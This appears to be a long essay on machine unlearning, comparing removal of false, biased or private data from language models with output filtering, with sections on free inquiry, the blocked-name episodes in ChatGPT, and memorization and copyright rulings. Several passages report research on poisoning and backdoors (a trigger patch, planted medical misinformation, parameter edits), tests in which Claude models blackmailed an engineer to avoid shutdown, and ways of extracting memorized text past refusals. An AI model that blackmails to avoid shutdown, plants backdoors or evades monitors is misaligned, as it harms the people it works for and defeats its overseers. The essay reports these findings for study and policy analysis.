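Removing private but accurate data to honor a person's right usually makes a model slightly worse, whereas removing false or biased data should make it better. A person who requests removal can also say which data is hers, but a developer looking for bad data will miss some of it. If the developer then retrains from scratch on everything else, the new model learns the error again from the missed examples. Retraining is therefore no longer the standard for judging other methods.

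Goel and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. They added a tiny white patch to 1 percent of the training pictures and gave those pictures the same wrong label, so that the model would apply that label to any picture with the patch. Retraining without the altered pictures that the developer had found brought no improvement when these were less than 80 percent of the total altered. Another method, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the pictures found, worked when the developer had found only 10 percent, but it lowered the model's accuracy on other pictures by three to nine percentage points.

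The same method failed completely when the researchers swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs. The effect of the white patch seemed to depend on a few parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. A common misconception in a language model is probably more like the swapped labels, because it appears in many documents and in different words.

### How an owner can tell that something is false

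The experiments relied on the assumption that a developer will recognize a bad example when they look at it. With text, whether they can depends on what makes the statement wrong.

Planted data is the easiest to condemn because someone inserted it to deceive. The model's owner can object to how it got there as well as to its content. An owner can also be confident about settled errors, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have contradicted that claim, and the best-known paper supporting it has been retracted.

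Outdated facts are different because they used to be true. Liu gives the example of "Biden is the US president", which appears in news articles, books and casual messages. Even if an owner could delete every instance, the model might no longer give the right answer when asked who was president in 2022. The model needs to learn when the statement was true, which deletion does not teach it.

Economists who have read the same studies disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A model owner who deleted one side's papers would be taking a position in the dispute, not correcting an error. No study could disprove the opinion that eating meat is wrong. Someone may have another reason to remove that opinion from a model, but they can't call the removal a correction.

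### Planted medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested how little planted text it takes to affect a model by putting medical misinformation into about 0.001 percent of the training tokens. Harmful answers increased by 4.8 percent, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the attack as cheap and technically simple. The model's scores on standard tests did not change, so an owner who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

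The team left the planted text in place and wrote a program that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, but nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. This is a form of suppression, and it depends on someone keeping the database correct and up to date.

An attacker can also plant a falsehood in a model without changing the training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical claims into a model by directly changing about 1 percent of its parameters. Deleting training documents would not fix such a model, and its owner would do better to restore a copy from before the attack.

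### Whether a model needs to have seen falsehoods

Removing every mention of a false claim makes it harder for a model to correct that claim. When a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, a useful answer explains where the claim came from and why researchers rejected it. Fact-checkers have to repeat the claims they rebut, so a filter that searches for a claim will also delete its rebuttals.

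*Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that when models repeat a false claim, they often add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language, which make the claim more persuasive and easier to remember.

Most of the evidence on whether models benefit from seeing bad text concerns abusive text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models that had seen toxic text in training ended up safer, apparently because they had learned to represent what they should avoid. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the SafeLM project, whose developers combined filtering with rewriting unsafe documents as safer ones and marking harmful text with a special tag. These results may not carry over to falsehoods, because an insult is usually recognizable from its wording, but a false claim about a drug can look exactly like a true one. The results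 support labeling false text more than leaving it unmarked.

Even a model that has learned the truth may write something false if a user asks for it. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, researchers asked models, for example, to warn people off a brand-name drug and recommend the generic version, which is the same medicine. The models often complied, although they could match the brand and generic names. Removing falsehoods from their training data would not have prevented this, because the fault was in how they responded to the request.

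### Biased associations and political slant

True sentences can produce bias. Most nurses are women, and accurate writing about hospitals reflects this. A model trained on it may assume that a particular nurse is a woman, or rank a man lower when he applies for a nursing job. The model should keep the fact about the profession but stop applying it to individuals. No set of documents produces only that habit, so further training on the behavior itself is more promising than deleting text.

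Such training can cause errors of its own. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), states that one major model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini produced pictures like these in early 2024, after Google tuned it to show a wider range of people. Showing a range makes sense when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, because no particular race or sex is correct, but a picture of George Washington should show a white man.

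Political slant is harder to measure. Sun Media (2026) reports on a *Washington Post* analysis of chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view.

These figures are good evidence that the models lean left on the issues tested. They don't show how often a fair model would give each side, because some political questions have factual answers, and giving both sides of those questions equal weight would mislead people. The figures also don't identify any documents that an owner could remove. The slant may come from the overall mix of training data or from the people who rated the models' answers during later training.

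### Stories about AI that misbehaves

Some researchers have considered filtering out texts about badly behaved AI, from science fiction to research on AI safety. They worry that a model will learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to act and then act that way, even though most of the texts are not false.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 percent of the main training data. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own.

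The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of scenarios but not those in the second.

| Training data | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Bad behavior added | 51 | 40 |
| Good behavior added | 9 | 6 |

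Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both was no better than adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in their good examples often considers the harmful action before rejecting it. A model that has never read about such choices has no chance to learn to do this. However, the models trained on the good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

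OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on some of the same invented documents, then on reasoning through mathematics and coding problems. After that, the documents had little effect except on questions that closely resembled them. In tests of ordinary conversation, a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs usually did as well as one trained on documents about good ones, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the issue more prominent to the model, so it learns good behavior more easily later. OpenAI did not test filtering.

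Anthropic's researchers also added text. In a test scenario, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model relying on expectations it had probably learned from science fiction. They reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent by training it on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave. These documents explained the principles behind good behavior, which may be why they worked better than the scenarios OpenAI used. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had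 been trained on first.

The case for filtering out these texts is therefore weak. The only direct evidence comes from small models choosing between two written options, and another method worked better in those tests. Tice and colleagues would still consider filtering some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model might use them to work out when someone is monitoring it. This is an argument for removing dangerous knowledge, so it requires evidence that the material is dangerous.

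### Who defines falsehood

The main objection to removal as correction is that whoever decides what counts as false gains power over what people learn. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. The objection is more serious than it looks from the encyclopedia comparison, because a reader can check an editor's wrong "correction" against an old edition in a library, whereas users of a model can't see what its owner removed.

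China's national standard for generative AI services took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's English translation, describes the standard as a set of safety requirements, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Developers must filter all training data and may not use any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". An appendix lists 31 risks. Many, such as defamation, ethnic hatred and discrimination by sex or age, would be uncontroversial elsewhere. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, "harming the national image" and spreading "false and harmful information".

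Under the standard, developers should make answers agree better with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". These can conflict, since most people may believe something that the evidence contradicts. If officials also influence what people hear, a test of mainstream opinion partly measures that influence. The standard does discourage evasion. A model may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite prohibited content, and developers must check that it answers questions about China's political system and history. But a fluent answer can omit the same facts as a refusal without alerting the user that anything is missing.

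The American order, framed as a defense of accuracy, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology that distorts the truth is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include not only distorting facts about race or sex but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

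That definition treats different kinds of dispute as the same. A picture of a Black George Washington is a factual error. Scholars disagree about how far systemic racism explains differences in income, and a neutral model would have to explain the concept to describe their disagreement.

The order is much narrower than the Chinese standard. It covers only what the government buys and does not require anyone to delete training data. The guidance for carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), comes from the White House budget office (OMB). According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the guidance bans no particular model and asks vendors how they built, trained and modified theirs. It also tells agencies to let their staff report answers that break the principles, and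 it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI is "unworkable" and that companies will change their models' speech to suit current politics. His fear is reasonable, because a company that sells one model to everyone may adjust it for all its users to keep a government contract. But any buyer may ask for an accurate product, and outsiders can check what companies disclose. The order would be easier to defend if it had required neutrality without singling out one ideology.

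### Adding corrections and stating uncertainty

An owner can often correct a model without deleting anything. For the vaccine claim, the owner can add documents that describe the claim and the evidence against it. For an outdated fact, the owner can add newer documents and attach dates to the old ones. This gives the owner less power over what people learn than deletion would, because users can still ask about the rejected claim and judge the reasons for rejecting it.

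For contested claims, the American order sensibly requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model that follows this rule would describe the disagreement about the minimum wage and say which evidence each side relies on. The rule would do harm if an owner also applied it to settled questions, because telling a parent that scientists are unsure whether vaccines cause autism would misinform them.

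Corrections don't help against a hidden trigger, or "backdoor", like Goel's white patch, because the model's owner may not know what the trigger is. The Chinese standard suggests machine unlearning as one way to deal with backdoors. Unlearning the trigger takes away nothing that users need or would want to learn.

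## The case for leaving knowledge in and controlling outputs

An owner who corrects a false claim by adding better documents leaves the claim in the model. Some people would leave nearly every target in and control the model's outputs instead, and the example of pharmacists helps explain why. Pharmacists know which doses of a drug would kill a patient, and this knowledge makes patients safer because it lets pharmacists spot dangerous prescriptions. The law restricts what pharmacists dispense, and to whom, without restricting what they know.

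On this view, a model owner should govern what a model outputs and how people use it. If a model has learned someone's phone number, the harm happens when a stranger gets the number, not when the model learns it. A control on outputs acts at that point, and an owner can apply it the same day. The control can also differ between users. For example, a nurse on a poison hotline may need to know how much of a weedkiller is fatal. An owner that filters such answers can make an exception for the hotline, but if the owner has removed the fact, the model can't give it to the nurse.

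### Five mismatches

Much of the technical case comes from Bogen and colleagues, who list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods can do:

- Suppression does not replace removal. If a law orders a company to take someone's records out of its training data, a filter that hides the records does not comply.
- Removing training data does not guarantee anything about outputs. An owner could delete every official picture of Spiderman, and the model might still draw him from photographs of people in Halloween costumes.
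- A model is not the same thing as its outputs. After an owner retrains without a woman's records, a user can type in her address and other details, and the model may still infer her illness from the records of similar people.
- Outputs are not the same thing as their uses. Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it at home is unlikely to be liable for infringement, but someone who sells the same picture may be.
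- Unlearning affects things that nobody targeted. A method that suppresses Spiderman may also suppress other superheroes with similar colors.

These points don't all favor output controls. A person who objects that a company used her data without her consent gets little from a filter, as Bogen and colleagues accept. If harm depends on what people do with an output, a filter can't prevent all of it, so the model's owner also needs rules about acceptable use. The case against removal rests mainly on examples like Spiderman and the woman's illness, in which the owner carries out the requested removal and the model still produces the unwanted output.

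This is why Bogen and colleagues warn against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this to the older hope for a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones, which the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody has found a reliable way to build one. They point out that a machine too limited to design a bioweapon, such as a toaster, is also too limited to do much else.

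The warning is too strong for some targets. O'Brien's team kept precise biology facts out of small models and found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But the warning probably becomes more accurate as models improve, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in cryptography can probably also work out much of what its owner left out of its training data.

### What a filter has to know

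An output filter can recognize Spiderman only if its developers built it from pictures or descriptions of him. Bogen and colleagues conclude that an owner who removes the character from a model may still be unable to remove him from the whole system, which includes the filters and interface. Facebook faced the same problem before generative AI. When it tried to stop the spread of intimate pictures posted without consent, it asked users to upload the pictures to another Facebook tool so that it could recognize them.

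Storing a digital fingerprint instead of the original helps, though not always. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so anyone who obtained a simple fingerprint of Susan's phone number could use a computer to fingerprint every possible number and find the match. Fingerprints also catch only copies and near-copies. To catch a paraphrase or a disguised request, a filter must have learned something about the subject.

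A model that has learned nothing about nerve agents may fail to detect that a series of innocent-looking questions is leading to one. Defenders of output control can use this as an argument for leaving dangerous knowledge in, but it shows only that some part of the system needs the knowledge. An owner could train a separate classifier on dangerous papers and have it output only "allow" or "block", which would help an attacker much less than a model that can explain the papers.

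### Free inquiry

John Stuart Mill thought even a false opinion is worth hearing, because people who never hear the truth challenged forget the reasons for it. But he didn't think every use of an opinion deserves protection. In *On Liberty*, he allows newspapers to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but says a speaker may deserve punishment for telling this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

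Mill's discussion of poisons is even closer to the problem of dual-use knowledge. He wrote that a government would be right to ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder. Since poisons also have useful purposes, he preferred that sellers label them and record who bought them and why. An owner that leaves chemistry in its model and checks who asks for the dangerous parts follows roughly the same plan.

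Free speech groups now make related arguments about AI. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution lets Americans encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. FIRE, an American free speech organization, holds that people keep their right to receive speech even when a machine generated it. It warns of a future in which chatbots resemble China's DeepSeek, which avoids subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen even when people use it in the West. Aswad (2026) notes in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that legal scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment covers AI outputs.

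Jacob Mchangama, who founded the think tank The Future of Free Speech, complains that officials now press AI companies about much more than clearly illegal content such as child abuse images. He cites a warning from the Dutch data protection authority that chatbots' voting advice favored parties of the far left and far right. This is a weak example, because a public warning doesn't remove anything from a model and voters have good reason to want it. An order to remove a political subject from a model would be much more serious.

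The constitutional argument applies to governments, and it may protect an owner who removes knowledge from a model. Barthold argues that the First Amendment also covers a company's choices about training data and guardrails. Whether an owner should remove a subject is then an ethical question. Mill's reasoning still applies, because he feared the pressure of majority opinion as much as the law.

His reasoning also counts against filters. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* argues that a chatbot's refusals can limit what people can think about, and that this is worse than moderation on social media because the conversation is private. DeepSeek's avoidance of certain topics is also a problem of outputs, whatever the model has learned. Someone who cares about free inquiry should therefore want few restrictions of either kind. Open refusals have the advantage that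 users know to look elsewhere and the owner can withdraw them when critics object.

### Objecting to the holding itself

Susan may not want the model to have her number at all. Aslam and colleagues defend this objection by comparing her situation to living in a state that records its citizens' movements but promises not to look at the records. The comparison is persuasive because the records give officials power over people even while nobody opens them. A later government could break the promise, or a thief could steal the records. Similarly, a model's owner could remove the filter, sell the model or lose the parameters to a thief.

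Arve Hjalmar Holmen has made a complaint of this kind. ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began to search the web for information about people, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he and the privacy organization noyb still worry that the model has retained the false story. In a statement quoted by BGR, noyb lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues that AI companies cannot just "hide" false information from users while they continue to process it internally. In 2024 noyb had complained about a person whose birthday ChatGPT got wrong. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it had no way to fix the error and could only stop ChatGPT from answering some prompts.

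The objection is strongest when a company has trained a model on a document about someone who never agreed to it. It is weaker for Holmen, since there may be no stored accusation to object to. It doesn't support requests based on danger, such as a request to remove a virology paper, because nobody is the subject of that paper in the way a citizen is the subject of a police file. People who want the paper removed have to argue from what the model might do with it.

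### When filters fail

In *Technologist Roundtable*, Gray and Smith (2025) summarize a July 2025 meeting of researchers and data protection regulators. The researchers agreed that most developers were using filters to suppress unwanted outputs, and that neither retraining nor approximate unlearning was yet routine. At least one researcher thought filters were inadequate because users can often get past them by rewording a request, and argued that people should care about what a model stores, regardless of what it normally outputs.

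In 2023, Google researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat text "forever". ChatGPT now refuses such requests, which blocks this method. But the memorized text is still in the model, and anyone who finds another method could extract it.

Output control is harder to defend for open-weight models, because their users can leave the filter off. Its defenders have to say that developers should either not release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities or remove more from the model first.

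### The blocked names

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that any conversation containing the name "David Mayer" ended in an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same result for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the television presenter David Faber and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection official. The article attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops the output when one of these names appears, whatever the conversation is about.

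Hood's name was probably the first on the list. In 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he was the whistleblower. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Scorza had asked for his data to be deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name.

ChatGPT had generated a false sexual harassment accusation against Turley, citing a nonexistent *Washington Post* article, but he had not asked OpenAI for anything. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that OpenAI never contacted him, and asks whether people should have a "right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten. His complaint is reasonable, because the filter that hid one false accusation also hid his career, just as Hood's filter hid that Hood was a whistleblower.

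The filter also affected people who merely shared a blocked name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort the class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that someone could end another person's chat by hiding the name in faint type inside a picture. Developers could easily avoid the block by using OpenAI's models through its API, where the same names caused no trouble.

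Precise removal would have been better than the broad filter, but it was probably not available. If ChatGPT confused Hood with the people he had exposed, the relevant training documents were accurate reports of the scandal, and deleting them would also have erased the record of his good conduct. A filter that blocked only claims that he had committed a crime would have served him better than either the broad filter or deletion. The episode is good evidence against crude filters, but weaker evidence for removal.

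OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days, explaining that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still ended chats at the time of a report in early December, Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*

OpenAI now has a more careful procedure, which it describes in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. People who want ChatGPT to stop giving out information about them must identify the information, link to chats where it appears, explain their objection and prove their identity. OpenAI then weighs factors much like Europe's delisting criteria. It warns that it cannot investigate disputed facts itself, so a man like Dorian would have to supply his own evidence.

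Because applicants must name particular details, this procedure should cause fewer problems for people who share their names. It only keeps information out of ChatGPT's responses, so it will not satisfy anyone who objects to the model retaining that information. It also does not help Turley, who wanted ChatGPT to talk about him accurately.

### Requests this view would still grant

Mill's rule for poisons suggests where a defender of output control should accept removal. Images of child sexual abuse qualify because they have no innocent use. Bogen and colleagues think removal may also be possible for intimate pictures of adults posted without consent and for the structure of the smallpox virus. An owner can search a dataset for each of these and delete it with little loss to other users.

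Bogen and colleagues also accept that deleting someone's data may be the right remedy when the complaint is about consent. A developer could therefore leave Susan's sentence out of the next training run and use a filter to protect her until then. If a company has inferred her illness and stored it as a separate record, it should delete the record. Bogen and colleagues suggest a regulator could ask for reasonable efforts to remove the specific data and suppress related outputs, without imposing huge fines if something similar still gets through.

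A model's owner would add a filter to stop the model from reciting a novelist's book, and would remove the book from the model only if the law required her permission for training. If someone asked the owner to remove high-school chemistry or an artist's style, the owner would at most restrict particular outputs. The owner of an open-weight model can't enforce such restrictions, so it should agree to remove more before release, including some dual-use virology that the owner of a closed model could keep.

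## Whether a model contains what it was trained on

People who would filter a model's outputs rather than remove a novel from it often also argue that the model never contained the novel, because training picks up patterns from text and discards the text itself. If they are right, a novelist can ask the model's owner to drop her book from the dataset and block copies of it in the outputs, but she has no claim against the model. If the parameters hold a copy, she can object to the model itself. The same question arises for Susan's phone number.

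*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested two claims made in court and found that each holds for only some books. AI companies say that models contain only "statistical correlations", while authors describe them as giant copying machines.

### Measuring memorization

Researchers usually take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and calculate how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. A model produces text one token at a time, so the answer is a product of 50 probabilities:

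p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gives to the correct second token after the first, and so on. If every correct token has a 90 percent chance, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, and the model will reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts. If every correct token has a 50 percent chance, p falls to about one in a quadrillion. A long passage therefore almost never gets a high probability unless the model has memorized it.

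Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1 percent. To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, they also tested books published after the models' training ended. In one such novel, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely passage had a p about ten trillion times smaller than the threshold.

Matches are weaker evidence of memorization when the text is formulaic. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that one model completed 1.6 percent of a set of Python functions nearly word for word, but a reference model completed 1.2 percent. Only 0.5 percent of the functions were matched by the first model but not by the reference model.

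Susan's phone number is short but hard to guess, so if a model gives it a probability of even 1 percent after her name, the model has almost certainly learned it.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half the books at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book they calculated how much of the text lay in passages that a model would reproduce with at least a given probability.

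The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in the Meta case. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Share of book at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
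| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But a model with a low average can still have memorized a particular book completely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. When given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with differences mostly in formatting, so "statistical correlations" is a poor description of what it learned from that book.

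Models of similar size can also memorize very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Within Meta's Llama series, newer models had generally memorized more than older ones of about the same size.

These figures are minimums. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorized about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, but nearly 80 percent when given 800. Even with longer context, most of the text of some books could not be extracted.

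### Books in commercial models

Some commercial chatbots can be made to recite most of a book, despite safeguards against it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

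*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Most of the tests on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text, although Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*. Even the 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words. None of the four models could continue *The Duchess War*, a historical romance, even roughly. As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and they couldn't continue that either. All four models are now more than a year old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

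GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show that it had memorized little of the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such refusals. In its tests on 81 books, models given further training reproduced between 2.5 and more than 15 times as much of each book as the ordinary version of GPT-4o did, counting runs of at least five words. For 51 of the books, the further training used only the works of a different author, Haruki Murakami. The models could hardly have learned those books from Murakami's, so most of the additional text was probably in the parameters already. Some five-word runs are common phrases, but these alone would not explain such a large increase.

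### The courts in Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model can be an infringing copy. In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The lyrics had all been in ChatGPT's training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a particular song were, and it had produced altered versions of the lyrics without searching the web.

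The court ruled for GEMA on the main points. According to the headnotes of the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), memorizing lyrics in a model counts as copying them, because the parameters fix the text physically and a prompt can make it perceptible again. No one has to find a separate record of each song inside the model. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court thought the lyrics too long and complex for the model's output to match them by chance. The court also considered it irrelevant that the model holds the lyrics only as probabilities.

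The order forbids OpenAI to copy the lyrics in its models and, separately, to reproduce them in ChatGPT's answers. A good output filter would satisfy only the second part. To satisfy the first, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from its models, get permission, or possibly move the models abroad, since Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany.

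A guest post, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that reproducing a few lines does not prove that a model stores the work in a legally relevant sense. It cites an estimate that language models can store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that comes to about 31.5 gigabytes, enough for the plain text of roughly 116,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Such a model could easily store *Harry Potter* and nine songs, even though it has far too little room for all its training data. The estimate helps explain why models memorize so little of most books, but it is not evidence that they memorize none. The post's objection is stronger for fragments, since reproducing a 25-word chorus is much weaker evidence of storage than reproducing a chapter.

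The same court went further in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) barred Suno from storing six musical works, including "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", in a model in Germany "in the form of parameters" or other data structures. GEMA's side had entered the original lyrics, a style and a title, then repeated the prompt between 4 and 176 times, depending on the song. Even one reproduction in 176 attempts is unlikely to be chance if the melody is long and distinctive. But a user who has to try that often, and who supplies the lyrics, bears more of the responsibility for the result.

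In the London case, Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts. It was left arguing that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into Britain.

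The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but not that Stability AI's model was one. She wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025), and this finding was enough to defeat Getty's copyright claim. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge also found evidence that Stability AI had trained on Getty's pictures, and held that offering the model for download in Britain counted as importing it.

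The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty did not claim the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The Munich court had the lyrics and ChatGPT's versions to compare. Both courts treated storage as decisive. The London judge did not have to decide what would follow if a model could reproduce a particular photograph, so the London ruling only weakly supports the view that no model ever contains a copy.

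Hogan Lovells lists appeals as pending in both the Munich case and the London case, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. A related case, C-250/25, was also before the EU's highest court when Meese (2025) wrote *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*.

American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself a copy or adaptation of the books it was trained on. Cooper and colleagues think their results could support the argument for some books, such as *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, though fair use might still protect the model. They also think the results make it hard for authors to sue as a group over memorization, because a model may contain one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

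### Hamburg and the European Data Protection Board

The most confident denial that models contain personal data came from Hamburg's data protection authority, which argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) that language models store none. A name such as Mia Müller enters the model as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how often such fragments occur together. On this view, people can demand the correction or erasure of what a chatbot says about them, but they have no such rights over the model. The view also implies that a company can lawfully use a model that another developer trained unlawfully.

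The argument from fragments would also apply to an ordinary letter about Mia Müller, which a computer stores as numbers that mean nothing individually. Yet the stored letter is still about her. Hamburg replies that software can turn those numbers back into the exact letter, whereas nothing can restore a model's whole training set. That is true, but Susan is asking about only one sentence in the set.

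European law counts information as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Hamburg also doubted that extracting training data meets this test, because it takes expertise and checking the result requires access to the training data. This argument has become weaker since 2024. Ahmed and colleagues recovered three quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini for about $2.44. But that book is quoted all over the internet, while a private person's phone number may appear on a single page, so the experiments on books don't show that Susan's number would be as easy to recover.

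In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected a single answer for all models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal training data from it, directly or through queries, is "insignificant". The opinion says regulators should decide this case by case, considering the cost, the available technology and who can get access to the model. If a developer unlawfully trained a model that still contains personal data, the violation may make its later use unlawful. If the model is anonymous, the EU's privacy law no longer applies to it.

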